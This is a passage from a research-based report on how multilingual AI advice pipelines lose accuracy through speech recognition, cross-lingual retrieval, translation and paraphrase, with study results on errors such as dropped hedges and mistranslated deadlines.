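Averaged over both directions, accuracy on the laws fell when the question and the laws were in different languages, from 68% to 49% with the embedding model BGE-M3 and from 68% to 30% with another, M-E5. On travel questions, it fell from 84% to 75% with BGE-M3 and from 86% to 50% with M-E5. In the direction that matters most for people who can't read English, the results differed more sharply from one model to the other. When Arabic speakers asked about English laws, accuracy did not fall with BGE-M3 but fell about 30 points with M-E5. An operator that picked the wrong embedding model could make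 the service much worse for them, and might not notice if it tested only in English.

To find the cause, Amiraz and colleagues limited each search to the language of the document that held the answer, and the gap almost disappeared. The embedding models could match an Arabic question to an English passage, but they were poor at ranking English and Arabic passages against each other and placed passages in the favoured language above the right one.

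Retrieval therefore explains most of the gap, but probably not all of it. For English questions about Arabic laws, BGE-M3 found a suitable passage 56% of the time, but only 30% of the answers were right. When the questions and laws were both in English, the figures were 86% and 68%, so something also seems to go wrong after the search when the evidence is in Arabic.

Amiraz and colleagues had the system take ten passages from each language instead of the top 20 overall. The system then found the right passage about 3 to 5 points more often with BGE-M3 and about 20 points more often with M-E5. They don't yet know how well this would work with many languages or a very uneven library.

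A service with an all-English library avoids this ranking problem, but could face it as soon as it adds documents in a local language. For example, if a Kenyan farm service added a few good Swahili guides to hundreds of English ones, the search might return the Swahili guides too rarely or too often.

### Answers in the wrong language

A model that reads English evidence sometimes answers in English even when the user wrote in another language. Li, Xu and Xie (2025) studied this in *Language Drift in Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, using two fairly small models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They kept the question, instructions and worked examples in one language and changed only the language of the evidence. On one collection, LLaMA3-8B answered Chinese questions in Chinese 92.0% of the time with Chinese evidence and 68.4% of the time with English evidence. When it switched languages,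 it usually switched to English, even if the evidence was in Arabic or Russian.

GPT-4o rated about 55% of LLaMA's answers to Chinese questions with English evidence as matching the reference in meaning. This suggests that the model often found the right answer in the passage but failed to keep to the right language when writing it.

Before choosing each word or piece of a word, a model gives every candidate a score. The fix that Li, Xu and Xie propose multiplies that score by 1.1 for candidates in the user's language and by 0.9 for those in other languages. With English evidence, this raised the share of answers written in Chinese from 68.4% to 90.6%, and the answers also came closer to the reference. A complete ban on other languages cut the model's reasoning short and made its answers worse.

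These results seem to conflict with those of Ranaldi and colleagues, who found that CrossRAG, which uses only English evidence, answered in the right language more often than MultiRAG. Both teams tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The prompts may explain the difference, since Li, Xu and Xie included worked examples, which improved the answers but made drift more common.

Answering in the wrong language is one of the less worrying failures for oversight, because a user who gets English instead of Chinese knows immediately that something is wrong. A translate-retrieve-translate pipeline mostly prevents this failure by translating every answer at the end, but this adds another step that can go wrong.

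### French questions about Canadian rules

Most of these tests use trivia or encyclopedia questions. The questions in *Évaluer et atténuer les différences de performance des GML* (Knowles, Azadi and colleagues, 2026) are closer to what people ask public services. The researchers, at Canada's National Research Council, wrote 104 questions in matching English and French versions and took the correct answers from trusted sources. Just over half the questions were about Ontario's vaccination schedule. The others covered winter tyres in Quebec, driving licences in British Columbia, health insurance in Alberta, road rules in New Brunswick, and hunting and fishing in Nunavut.

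Three small models, Phi-4-mini, Granite 3.2 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, answered the questions without any documents to consult, giving 312 answers in each language. Annotators fluent in the language of each answer marked every correct part and every error.

| Result | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, with no errors | 62 | 39 |
| Incomplete, with at least one error | 137 | 175 |

These scores are poor in both languages, but clearly worse in French. Knowles and colleagues then translated the French questions into English with Microsoft Word, collected English answers and translated those into French. This narrowed the gap. The benefit was doubtful for Granite, the best of the three in French. With translation, Granite gave six more answers that were complete and free of errors, but also nine more that contained an error. An operator who counted only the complete, error-free answers would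 have concluded that translation helped.

The study shows that translation can help even in a language with plenty of training text. It didn't include retrieval, so it can't show how well a pipeline uses official documents. Only one person annotated each translated answer about vaccines, so the evidence for the pipeline is weaker than the evidence for the comparison between French and English. Knowles and colleagues report that large commercial models gave much better answers on an improved set of questions, but the gap between the languages seemed to remain.

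A model that relies on its English-language knowledge may give advice meant for another country. Ontario recommends the hepatitis B vaccine in grade 7, while the United States at the time recommended it from birth, and some answers gave Ontario families the earlier timing. A service that works through English should check that its evidence comes from the right country.

### When sources in different languages disagree

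On some subjects, the language of the source can determine the answer. Li, Luo and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* using BordIRLines, a test with 720 questions about who owns 251 disputed territories, written in the languages of the countries that claim them. The researchers gave models Wikipedia passages in different combinations of 49 languages.

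When given no passages, models' answers tended to favour the country whose language the question was in. When Li, Luo and colleagues supplied passages only in another language, the bias reversed because the answers followed the viewpoint of the passages.

English-only search gave the most consistent answers across languages, but searching in several languages also improved consistency. The share of Command-R's answers that agreed across languages rose from 64.2% without retrieval to 74.3% with passages in the question's language, and to 78.7% with passages in all the relevant languages. GPT-4o became slightly less consistent when it read only passages in the question's language.

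Consistent answers can still be one-sided. When asked in Chinese who owns the Spratly Islands, GPT-4o named China if it had no passages and Vietnam if it had English passages, although most of those passages were neutral. Using the same English source for everyone also doesn't guarantee that everyone gets the same answer. When the researchers gave GPT-4o a single neutral English passage and asked for an explanation with citations, its answer depended on the language of the question. It said Vietnam's claims were "well-established" when asked in Vietnamese and answered with China's claim when asked in Chinese.

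*Faux Polyglot* (Sharma, Murray and Xiao, 2025) also found that models favour some languages over others when sources conflict. A benefits service will rarely face a question as contested as who owns the Spratly Islands, because an official rule usually settles the answer. A service that answers questions about history, politics or migration should tell users when sources disagree and which ones it used.

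### Which route suits which service

If the answers could be in several languages and good translation is available, CrossRAG has the best evidence. An operator with a fixed library could translate the documents in advance and pay a bilingual person to check the translations once. That would cost much less than checking every answer, but it wouldn't catch mistakes the model makes when it writes in the user's language.

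If all the good documents are in English, as they mostly are for the farm services in Kenya and Bihar, a wider search will find no more of them. Translating the question is then reasonable if the translator is strong. For a language like Gikuyu, an operator should also try searching with the original question, because a weak translator can do more harm than good. Embedding models may be weak in Gikuyu too, so only a test with real questions can show which search works better.

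A service whose library mixes languages should search each language separately, at least until its operators know that the embedding model ranks passages fairly across languages. MultiRAG becomes more attractive as models get better at reading several languages. GPT-4o, released in 2024, could already answer the "Barbie Girl" question from passages in mixed languages, so newer models may need CrossRAG's translation step less than these scores suggest.

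None of these studies tests a complete translate-retrieve-translate pipeline. Ranaldi and colleagues had models write directly in the user's language, so they didn't measure the effect of translating a finished draft. Knowles and colleagues translated in both directions but didn't use retrieval.

### What short answers leave out

Most of the questions have answers such as "Aqua" or "Mozart," and the scoring suits short answers like these. Ranaldi and colleagues' main measure counts an answer as correct if it contains the reference answer. If the Pashto speaker asked how long they had to apply for unemployment insurance, the reference would be "30 days." A reply containing those words would pass even if it also said the person was sure to qualify or included an invented condition. The measure based on three-character sequences has the same weakness.

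Amiraz and colleagues use a judge that compares the meaning of whole answers, and half of their questions are open-ended, so their test is closer to real advice. *XRAG* uses recent news and questions that need complex reasoning, which makes it harder for models to rely on memory. Knowles and colleagues come closest to measuring what a user of a public service needs, because they count missing information and errors separately.

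Short-answer tests can also reward guessing. When a question has a reference answer, "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a confident wrong answer. Someone asking about a benefit would be much better off with "I don't know", because they would then know to ask somebody else.

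## How facts change at each step

Checking the final answer for "30 days" can show that it is wrong, but not which step introduced the error. An operator needs to know the step, because a person who checks one step can't see errors in another.

The table uses the earlier example of the Pashto speaker who has lost a job and asks about unemployment insurance. The official page reads, "You may qualify if you apply within 30 days of losing your job." The errors in the table are invented.

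| Step | What goes wrong | What the Pashto speaker hears |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | The software misses the word for "unemployment," so the question is about "insurance benefits" | You have 60 days to apply (the rule for health insurance) |
| Translating the question | "I have lost my job" becomes "I gave up my job" | People who resign can't claim |
| Search | The word "benefits" brings up the page on disability benefits | You have 12 months to apply |
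| Drafting | The model leaves out the condition about applying in time | You may qualify for unemployment insurance |
| Translating the answer | "Within 30 days" becomes "after 30 days" | Wait 30 days, then apply |

An English speaker who compared each draft answer with the page the system had fetched would find that four of the five matched exactly. The remaining draft, in the fourth row, would contain nothing false, so a hurried checker might pass it too.

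### Misheard questions

The best evidence on speech comes from FarmerChat, an AI adviser run by Digital Green that has answered millions of questions from small farmers, many of them asked by voice. In *Model-Agnostic and Language-Agnostic Voice Pipeline Improvement for the Agriculture Domain*, Singh, Pedapudi and colleagues (2026) describe how their own service fails. A phone records the question and an outside provider turns it into text. The provider may reject a clip because of its length or noise, but after that nothing in the service rejects or reroutes a bad transcript. The rest of the system treats the transcript as if the farmer had typed it.

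Singh and colleagues compared one commercial speech model's transcripts with human ones and had a language model judge whether the farmer's point had been preserved. The point was lost in 6% of recordings with little noise, 7% with medium noise and 10% with a lot. In another 11% to 12%, it was only partly preserved. These figures are estimates because people haven't confirmed the language model's judgements.

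Noise seems to explain only a minority of the lost questions, so rejecting noisy recordings would probably leave most of the failures in place. In the team's earlier test, 81% of Hindi recordings had little noise and only 3% had a lot. If the same mix applies here, more than three-quarters of the lost questions came from the recordings with little noise.

Many errors swap a farming word for one that sounds like it. These are some of the most frequent in FarmerChat's Hindi recordings.

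| Farmer's word | Word in the transcript | Times recorded |
|---|---|---|
| davā (medicine or pesticide) | dāvā (claim) | 335 |
| khād (fertilizer) | khādya (food) | 194 |
| bīj (seed) | bīch (in-between) | 153 |
| ropne (to transplant) | rokne (to stop) | 88 |

Other people's voices cause errors too. In about one recording in five, someone besides the farmer speaks, often a relative or farm adviser who holds the phone. In one clip the helper asks, "Brother, which question are you going to ask?" and the farmer then says that the mustard has pests. A speech model that returns a single transcript can run the two speakers' words together.

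The team built software that picks out the farmer's voice before transcription, and tested it with four speech models on about 2,700 recordings in Hindi, Telugu and Odia. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, a 2026 model, the share of wrong words fell from 44% to 34%, which still leaves about one error for every three words the farmer spoke. On recordings with several speakers, the share fell from 83% to 48%.

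### Why the usual error rate can mislead

Engineers usually judge speech recognition by its word error rate:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the software replaced, D the number it dropped, I the number it added, and N the number the person spoke. Every word has the same weight, so mishearing "wheat" counts no more than mishearing "the."

*Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Indian Languages in Agricultural Contexts* (Chandrashekar, Singh and Pedapudi, 2026) proposes a measure that gives each word a weight from 1 to 4. Words for crops, pests and farming practices get 4; soil, weather and timing get 3; quantities and places get 2; and all other words get 1.

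farm-weighted error rate = total weight of the errors / total weight of the words spoken

A ten-word question with one crop name (weight 4) and nine ordinary words (weight 1 each) has a total weight of 13. Mishearing any one word gives a word error rate of 10%. On the weighted measure, mishearing the crop name gives 4/13, or 31%, and mishearing an ordinary word gives 1/13, or 8%.

Chandrashekar and colleagues ran up to ten speech systems on 10,934 recordings that FarmerChat had collected between June 2024 and February 2025. These were the three systems with the lowest word error rates in Hindi:

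| System | Word error rate | Farm-weighted error rate | Rank by farm-weighted rate, out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Speech-to-Text | 16.2% | 24.5% | 5th |
| Vaani | 16.6% | 14.4% | 2nd |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, main speaker only | 18.5% | 13.3% | 1st |

An operator choosing by word error rate would have picked Google, even though its mistakes fell more often on the words most important to the question. One recorded error turned gehun (wheat) into gaon (village). The ranking also differs by language. Sarvam AI's system did worse on the weighted measure than on word error rate in Odia, but much better on the weighted measure in Telugu.

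These systems are now dated, but the lesson about measurement still applies. A benefits service would need its own weights, with the heaviest on programme names, dates, amounts and words such as "not." It should also give timing more weight than the farm list does, since a deadline can decide a case.

### Why the failure is silent

When speech recognition software transcribes a farmer's question incorrectly, the farmer gets a confidently worded answer to a different question. The language model receives only the transcript, so it can't check the text against the recording. If "fertilizer for wheat" is transcribed as "food for wheat," the model will usually write just as fluent an answer.

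Each step also tends to remove the odd wording that could have alerted someone to an earlier error. A Hindi speaker might notice that a garbled Hindi transcript looks odd. But the translator turns it into normal English, the model drafts a well-organised reply to that English, and the last translation produces normal Hindi.

Translation models differ in how openly they fail. Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, tested Google Translate, Microsoft Translator and several language models on sentences about COVID-19 in 36 languages. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to translate 62% of the sentences in Dinka, a language of South Sudan, into English, often explaining that it didn't know the language well enough. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite produced English, but much of it was invented. It turned a sentence about soap into an instruction to kill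 people, and one about the World Health Organization not recommending coveralls into a statement that the organization had not yet approved masks against COVID-19. An operator reading only the English would probably question the first translation but could easily believe the second.

In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), scholars graded three commercial models' translations of Galen, an ancient Greek medical writer. The general sense usually survived, but critical errors clustered around rare technical terms. A reader who didn't know Greek couldn't have spotted them. The researchers suggest sending passages with rare terms to an expert first. The same approach might work for benefits pages, where the rare terms are often legal ones.

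### From a wrong question to a wrong page

A small mistake in translating the question into English can send the search to another subject, as in the earlier examples of "mosquitoes" for mushrooms and "Tinkerbell" for a nursery rhyme. The search can also fail without a mistranslation. *Cost-Efficient Cross-Lingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Low-Resource Languages* (Hossain, Subhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a farm adviser for Bengali speakers that searches English manuals. Farmers in Bangladesh may write "Magra" where the manuals have "Stem Borer," the name of a rice pest. If the translator copies the local name into English, the search has nothing to match it with.

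Their system keeps a list of such terms and adds the scientific name to the translated question. It also instructs the model to use only the passages it receives and to say when they don't contain the answer. Hossain and colleagues show only three sample questions, so it's hard to tell how well either measure works. The instruction should help when the search returns an unrelated page, but it won't help when the wrong page contains a plausible answer, as the health insurance page does for the Pashto speaker.

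Bansal and colleagues measured how often the first translation goes badly wrong. Four people compared the English output with correct English versions, without knowing which system had produced it. They gave the lowest score to sentences that made no sense or could mislead someone about health, safety, money or the law. The table shows how many sentences got that score.

| Translated into English from | Microsoft Translator | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
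|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 0–2.4% | 0–2.4% |
| Lingala | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| Tigrinya (Eritrean) | 11.3% | 6.6% |
| Dinka | Not supported | 38–60% |

The ranges show differences between raters, who each judged the same 42 sentences in Hindi and Dinka. For Lingala and Tigrinya, the raters judged 168 sentences between them. The samples are small, but the systems date from May and June 2026, so these rates are among the most current available. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is a lightweight, cheap model, and the strongest models may do better.

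For Hindi speakers, speech recognition probably spoils more questions than translation does. The comparison is rough because sentences about the pandemic use more standard language than farmers' questions, which contain local names and spellings. For Dinka speakers, translation is a serious problem even if they type.

The errors include the kinds that matter most in official advice. When translating from Lingala, Gemini dropped the "not" from a statement that Pakistan would not evacuate its citizens from China, and wrote that Pakistan would launch a person into space with China. It also changed "not eligible" to "not permitted to enter." When translating from Oromo, GPT-5.4 changed pigs and ducks to sheep and donkeys in a sentence about which animals the virus could infect. Someone who read only that English sentence would have no reason to doubt it.

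### What a hundred round trips do to a fact

A pipeline translates the question once and the answer once. Researchers have repeated translation many more times to see which facts change. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a model translated English texts into French, German, Dutch, Vietnamese, Chinese or Thai and back 100 times. The texts were 150 passages each from news articles, book summaries and film scripts.

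After each round trip, Mohamed and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet break the new English version into separate claims and check each against the original. The table shows the average slope of the resulting factuality score on the news articles. A more negative slope means the text lost accuracy faster.

| Language between the English versions | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| French | −0.004 | −0.007 |
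| German | −0.005 | −0.011 |
| Dutch | −0.005 | −0.011 |
| Vietnamese | −0.008 | −0.027 |
| Chinese | −0.011 | −0.024 |
| Thai | −0.018 | −0.038 |

Accuracy fell four to five times as steeply through Thai as through French. Mohamed and colleagues suggest this is because the models had seen less text in some languages during training. Similarity to English probably matters too, and the experiment can't separate the two causes.

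Longer chains did more damage. When each round trip ran through French, Thai, Chinese and German in a random order, the factuality score fell to 0.054 out of 1 by the tenth trip, meaning that almost nothing in the text still matched the original. However, ten such trips involve 50 translations, far more than any advice service makes.

A number can stay the same in translation while the fact around it changes. In one news story, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off the lorry and wrecked a £50,000 car. After the story was translated into Thai and back twice, the car was worth "up to £50,000." After ten rounds, a bus had received a $50,000 fine, and after 50, the bus had received $50,000 in compensation. Software that checked only for the figure 50,000 would have passed every version. Similarly, the Pashto answer can keep "30 days" while "within" becomes "after."

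Rewording within one language also caused losses. Mohamed and colleagues asked models to rephrase 30 news articles repeatedly while keeping the full meaning, and the facts still changed. This matters for the drafting step, where a model rewords an official page. The factuality score may understate the problem, because it covers only the claims in the new version and so doesn't count conditions that were dropped.

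Two changes reduced the drift. One was a lower temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters into the model's choice of words. With the temperature close to zero, accuracy slipped a little in the first two trips through French and then held steady. The other was a stricter prompt that told the model not to add, omit or change any detail. Both take almost nothing to implement, and an operator should use them. But the mistakes from the first two trips were still there after the hundredth, and an advice service makes at most one trip, so it operates in the stage where accuracy slips.

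The models have 7 to 9 billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones should drift more slowly. The order of the languages and the benefit of a strict prompt are more likely to carry over to newer models than the rates of drift.

### The last translation

Translating the answer into the user's language deserves the most attention. Bansal and colleagues found that nearly every system translated into English better than out of it, and the gap was widest for low-resource languages. A service can therefore translate a question reasonably well and still garble the reply.

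The researchers treated a translation system as usable if it passed thresholds of 30 on BLEU and 45 on chrF++, two measures of overlap with a human translation. In 2026, Microsoft Translator scored 13.6 and 39.5 when translating into Pashto. Its chrF++ score had fallen from 46.6 in 2023. Google Translate did better, with a BLEU score of 24.6, but still missed that threshold. These scores measure similar wording and don't measure how often a translation changes a deadline. Still, the fall in Microsoft's score suggests that an operator should test again after its supplier updates a model.

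*Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) counted harmful errors in translations of 34 sets of instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital had given to families. The researchers split the instructions into 148 sections of roughly 30 to 80 words. Microsoft's Azure AI Translator and professional translators each translated the sections into four languages. Other professional translators then graded the translations without knowing which ones were Azure's. The table shows the share of sections with an error that could harm the patient, impair care or delay it.

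| Language | AI translation | Professional translation |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% |

The study's examples of errors that harm the patient include omitting an instruction to take rescue medicine when a child feels unwell, and changing "feeding tube" to "test tube." The omission is more dangerous for a reader who can't check the English, because nothing on the page looks odd.

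The professionals' rates also matter. Bilingual review would have prevented a great deal of harm in Somali, but a service that relies on it should still expect to miss some errors.

The hospital chose Azure AI Translator, a dedicated translation system, partly because it feared a language model would invent things. Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of system in *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*. They used ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate to translate four short sets of discharge instructions into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese, and hospital translators checked the translations for possible harm.

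| Language | ChatGPT-4 | Microsoft Copilot | Google Translate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albanian | 0 of 4 sets | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Brazilian Portuguese | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Vietnamese | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

ChatGPT-4's clean record is encouraging, but twelve translations are too few to establish that it is safe. *Beyond translation*, a review of AI interpreting in health care, cites a 2025 study in which GPT-4 translated about 89% of sentences accurately into Russian, but up to 6% of the Russian instruction sets had potentially harmful errors.

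Differences between the texts probably explain much of the gap between the clean Vietnamese results and the 41% in Seattle. Wu and colleagues wrote instructions of 65 to 109 words for their test, while the Seattle hospital's real instructions ran to as many as 1,177 words. A service that tests itself on short, clean answers could also get results that look better than its actual performance.

These medical rates all describe older models. Wu and colleagues used the versions available in September 2024, and the Seattle instructions date from 2023 and 2024. Newer models have very likely reduced the errors, but nobody has published comparable counts for translation out of English with the best models of late 2026. Elliott, Guitard and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Systems for Language Translation of Health Information*, found 19 studies of AI translation of health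 material for the public, none of which involved patients. It is unclear how many of these errors a patient would notice.

### What a later step can repair

A later step can correct an error only if something in the remaining text points to the original meaning. Suppose the software transcribes the farmer's question as "How much food should I give my wheat?" A good language model will probably interpret "food" as fertilizer. There is a similar chance of correcting the error in the first row of the opening table, because "I have lost my job" still suggests which kind of insurance the Pashto speaker means.

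If the software replaces wheat with another crop, the question still makes sense, so later steps have no reason to correct it. A stronger model makes this worse in one respect, because it writes a better answer about the wrong crop. "I gave up my job" is the same kind of error. It is a normal thing to tell a benefits office, so every later step will treat it as true.

FarmerChat's team tried to repair farming words in transcripts with fixed rules and a list of about 18,000 terms. Of the nearly 14,000 pairs of similar-sounding words on the list, 74% had different meanings, so the rules left those alone. Across the four speech models, the repairs brought 37 transcripts closer to what the farmer had said, made 17 worse and left the error rate of 140 unchanged. The rules could restore a word that the software had turned into nonsense, but they couldn't choose between two real words such as "medicine"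 and "claim," or recover a dropped word.

Singh and colleagues have designed a further step that would mark doubtful words and pass them to the model writing the answer. The model could then hedge or ask the farmer to confirm the crop. They haven't measured how well this works, but asking makes sense because the farmer knows what the question was. The Pashto speaker could likewise confirm that they lost the job rather than quit, as long as the confirmation was translated correctly.

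The user can't help correct the answer, because the correct deadline appears only on the English page, which the user can't read. The final translator usually receives the draft without that page, so it can't restore a condition the draft left out. If the translator changes "within" to "after," the text-to-speech model, the only step left, reads the mistake aloud.

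## How expressions of doubt change in translation

An answer can mislead even if it keeps every fact. In the earlier unemployment insurance example, both Pashto answers gave the right benefit and deadline, so both would pass a check against a list of facts. But only one kept "may", from which a Pashto speaker can tell that other conditions could apply. Without that word, they might believe they are eligible, put off looking for other help, and learn weeks later that they hadn't worked long enough to claim.

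A translation can easily drop "may" because the sentence reads well without it. The word can also express either possibility, as in "you may qualify," or permission, as in "you may apply online." A translator has to work out which meaning the writer intended and find a word for it, and some languages divide these meanings differently. *Lost in Machine Translation* (2019) examined 500 pairs of different English sentences that shared a single German translation. In 16 pairs, the sentences differed in words such as "could" and "might," because the German verb "können" can cover both what is possible and what someone is able to do.

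People make these mistakes too, even in official documents. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, uses fixed phrases for probabilities. The Chinese edition of its 2007 report translated "unlikely" with a term that means "impossible." Harris, Corner and colleagues asked 84 students in China what probability the term implied, and 51% answered zero (*Lost in translation?*, 2013).

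### Sending doubt through 17 languages

*CONFI-Lingual* (Chechelnitsky, Ganesh Lakshmy and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of how machine translation changes expressions of doubt. The researchers had GPT-4o translate English sentences into another language and back, then checked whether the result sounded more or less confident than the original. They did this 3,570 times across 17 languages, 210 times for each.

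The researchers scored phrases such as "I'm pretty certain" using earlier research in which people saw an AI answer containing a given phrase and decided whether to accept it. Each phrase's score was the share of people who accepted the answer. A language model then turned each phrase into a sentence with a fun fact, such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's the case that honey actually never spoils." The researchers trained a statistical model to predict the scores from embeddings of these sentences. On phrases it hadn't seen in training, its predictions had a correlation of 0.907 with the real scores, where 1 would be perfect.

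They counted a change in confidence as significant if it was larger than 0.0321, the standard deviation of all the changes.

| Result after the round trip | Share of sentences | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| No significant change | 74.6% | 2,663 |
| More confident | 15.2% | 543 |
| Less confident | 10.2% | 364 |

The 74.6% is weak evidence that GPT-4o preserves confidence, because the threshold for counting a sentence as unchanged depends on the standard deviation of the changes themselves. A standard deviation measures how spread out a set of numbers is, and in most sets a large majority of the numbers lie within one standard deviation of the average. If GPT-4o had changed every sentence's confidence ten times as much, the threshold would also have been ten times higher, and the same 74.6% would have counted as unchanged. The direction of the changes is more useful. Of the sentences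 that crossed the threshold, about 60% became more confident and 40% less confident.

The scoring is also imprecise for such small changes. The model's average error on a phrase was 0.314, almost ten times the threshold. Some of that error should cancel out, because the model's errors on two similar sentences are probably similar, but many of the smaller changes could still be noise.

The tilt towards confidence was statistically significant in ten languages, but not in Mandarin, Japanese, Telugu, Kazakh, Indonesian, Quechua or Nepali. Seven of the eight languages in English's own family, Indo-European, had the tilt, compared with three of the other nine. This contradicts Chechelnitsky and colleagues' conclusion that increases are more likely in languages less similar to English. Pashto is also Indo-European, but they didn't test it. They had few sentences per language, so they could have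 missed a modest tilt in the seven languages without a significant result.

### Why quality scores miss it

Software that detects bad translations may not also detect lost hedges. Chechelnitsky and colleagues tested this in six languages with CometKiwi, a program that estimates a translation's quality without comparing it to a human version. The correlations between its scores and the change in confidence ranged from −0.060 to 0.079, and none was statistically significant.

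Part of the reason may be that CometKiwi scored only the translation out of English, while the change in confidence covered both directions. Another, simpler explanation is that a translation can drop "may" and still get nearly everything else right, so it deserves a fairly high quality score.

*ACES* (2022), a collection of deliberately flawed translations for testing software that scores translation quality, includes a set in which the translation changes how certain a statement is. In one example, a German sentence means that a freedom might end. The software scores a correct translation, in which the freedom "could end," and a wrong one, in which it "will end," and passes if the correct one scores higher. The published results combine these sentences with several other types of mistranslation. Across that group, CometKiwi scored the correct version higher about 82% of the time, and the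 average for 24 programs was about 67%.

That is a decent result for CometKiwi, but the test is easier than an operator's job. The operator has one translation, with no correct version to compare it with, and must decide whether its score is low enough to worry about. Sending low-scoring translations to a bilingual reviewer, as suggested earlier, would therefore help with garbled sentences but would probably miss most translations that drop a hedge.

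### What the English return can't show

In a translate-retrieve-translate pipeline, the user reads text that has been translated out of English. Chechelnitsky and colleagues scored only the English text they got after translation out of English and back, so they can't tell which of the two translations caused a change. These invented cases show how much their result can differ from what the user reads.

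| Pashto translation | English return | Result of the round trip | Effect on the Pashto reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps "may" | You are eligible | More confident | Not misled |
| Drops "may" | You may be eligible | No change | Misled |

The second case is plausible because a model trained on a lot of official English could put "may" back simply because such text often uses it. The 15.2% could therefore be higher or lower than the share of translations that would mislead someone.

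The paper also has a problem with its signs. It gives the change in confidence as

ΔC = C(S) − C(B)

where C(S) is the score of the source sentence and C(B) the score of the back-translation. If a sentence went from 0.5 to 0.6, this formula would give −0.1, so a positive result would mean that the sentence had become less confident. The text treats positive results as increases.

The researchers probably calculated the change correctly but printed the formula the wrong way round. If they instead used the formula as printed and misread the sign, the main finding is reversed, and GPT-4o made more sentences hesitant than confident. Their example supports the first explanation. After translation into Kannada and back, "I'm pretty certain it's" became "it may be surprising that," which they count as a decrease. The example also shows a weakness in the scoring, because "may" applies only to the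 surprise, and the fun fact itself is now stated without any doubt.

Even with the direction of the change settled, the test sentences differ greatly from official advice. They express a speaker's confidence in a piece of trivia, while "you may qualify" reflects conditions that the page hasn't listed. The test also used only one translator, GPT-4o.

### How models reword doubt in English

A model can drop a hedge while drafting its answer from the English page, before the answer is translated. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines this kind of rewording. In one of its examples, a radiology report gave chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for extra space behind a patient's breastbone. A model asked to paraphrase the report stated that the disease was the cause.

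They define the difference in certainty between an original text and its rewrite as

δ = c(rewrite) − c(original)

where c is how certain a text sounds, from 0 to 1. A positive δ means that the rewrite sounds more certain. Their main measure, certainty distortion, is the share of rewrites for which δ isn't zero.

In practice, the researchers use an LLM judge, gpt-5.4-mini, to compare the two texts rather than calculating c for each. The judge isn't told which text is the original. It rates which one sounds more certain, with five possible answers from "clearly A" to "clearly B." It judges each pair twice, with the order swapped, and the researchers count the pair as a tie if the two verdicts favor different texts.

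In a test of whether people would agree with the judge, 129 people compared 240 pairs. They often disagreed with one another, with agreement of about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge's correlation with the group's average view was 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual. The judge is therefore a reasonable substitute for one reader, but readers differ so much that the exact rates deserve less weight than the comparisons between them.

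The researchers used 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 from chest X-ray reports, half of which they chose because they contained a hedge or similar wording. The table shows the percentage of rewrites that changed how certain the sentence sounded.

| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as a news report | X-ray, paraphrased | X-ray, simplified for a patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
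| gpt-5.4-nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

Simplifying a report for a patient is probably the task here most like a benefits assistant's work. It has some of the lowest rates, but those rates are still high for a service that answers thousands of questions a day.

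Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. But gpt-5.4-nano and Llama did both about equally often on the science sentences, and Llama lowered certainty more often than it raised it on the X-ray sentences. The models were most likely to raise certainty where the original was most doubtful. Four of the five made 50% to 75% of the least certain science sentences sound more certain.

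Larger models didn't reliably do better when Belem and colleagues tested them on two of the tasks, using models from three companies. These are the results for the largest model from each company.

| Model | Science as news: raised | Science as news: lowered | X-ray paraphrase: raised | X-ray paraphrase: lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% | 16.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% | 17.4% | 10.0% |
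| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% | 15.5% | 3.1% |

When writing news, gpt-5.4 lowered certainty twice as often as it raised it, but on the X-ray sentences it raised certainty almost six times as often as it lowered it. Operators can't assume a model that is cautious with one kind of text will be cautious with another, so they should test the model on their own pages.

### Repeated rewrites and attempted fixes

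Some services reword a text more than once, for example by summarising a page, drafting an answer from the summary and then simplifying the draft. Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output up to five times. Most of the change in the science sentences came in the first rewrite, but the change in the X-ray sentences kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of the X-ray sentences sound more certain after one rewrite and 40% after five. The share that sounded less certain hardly changed, so the errors didn't cancel out.

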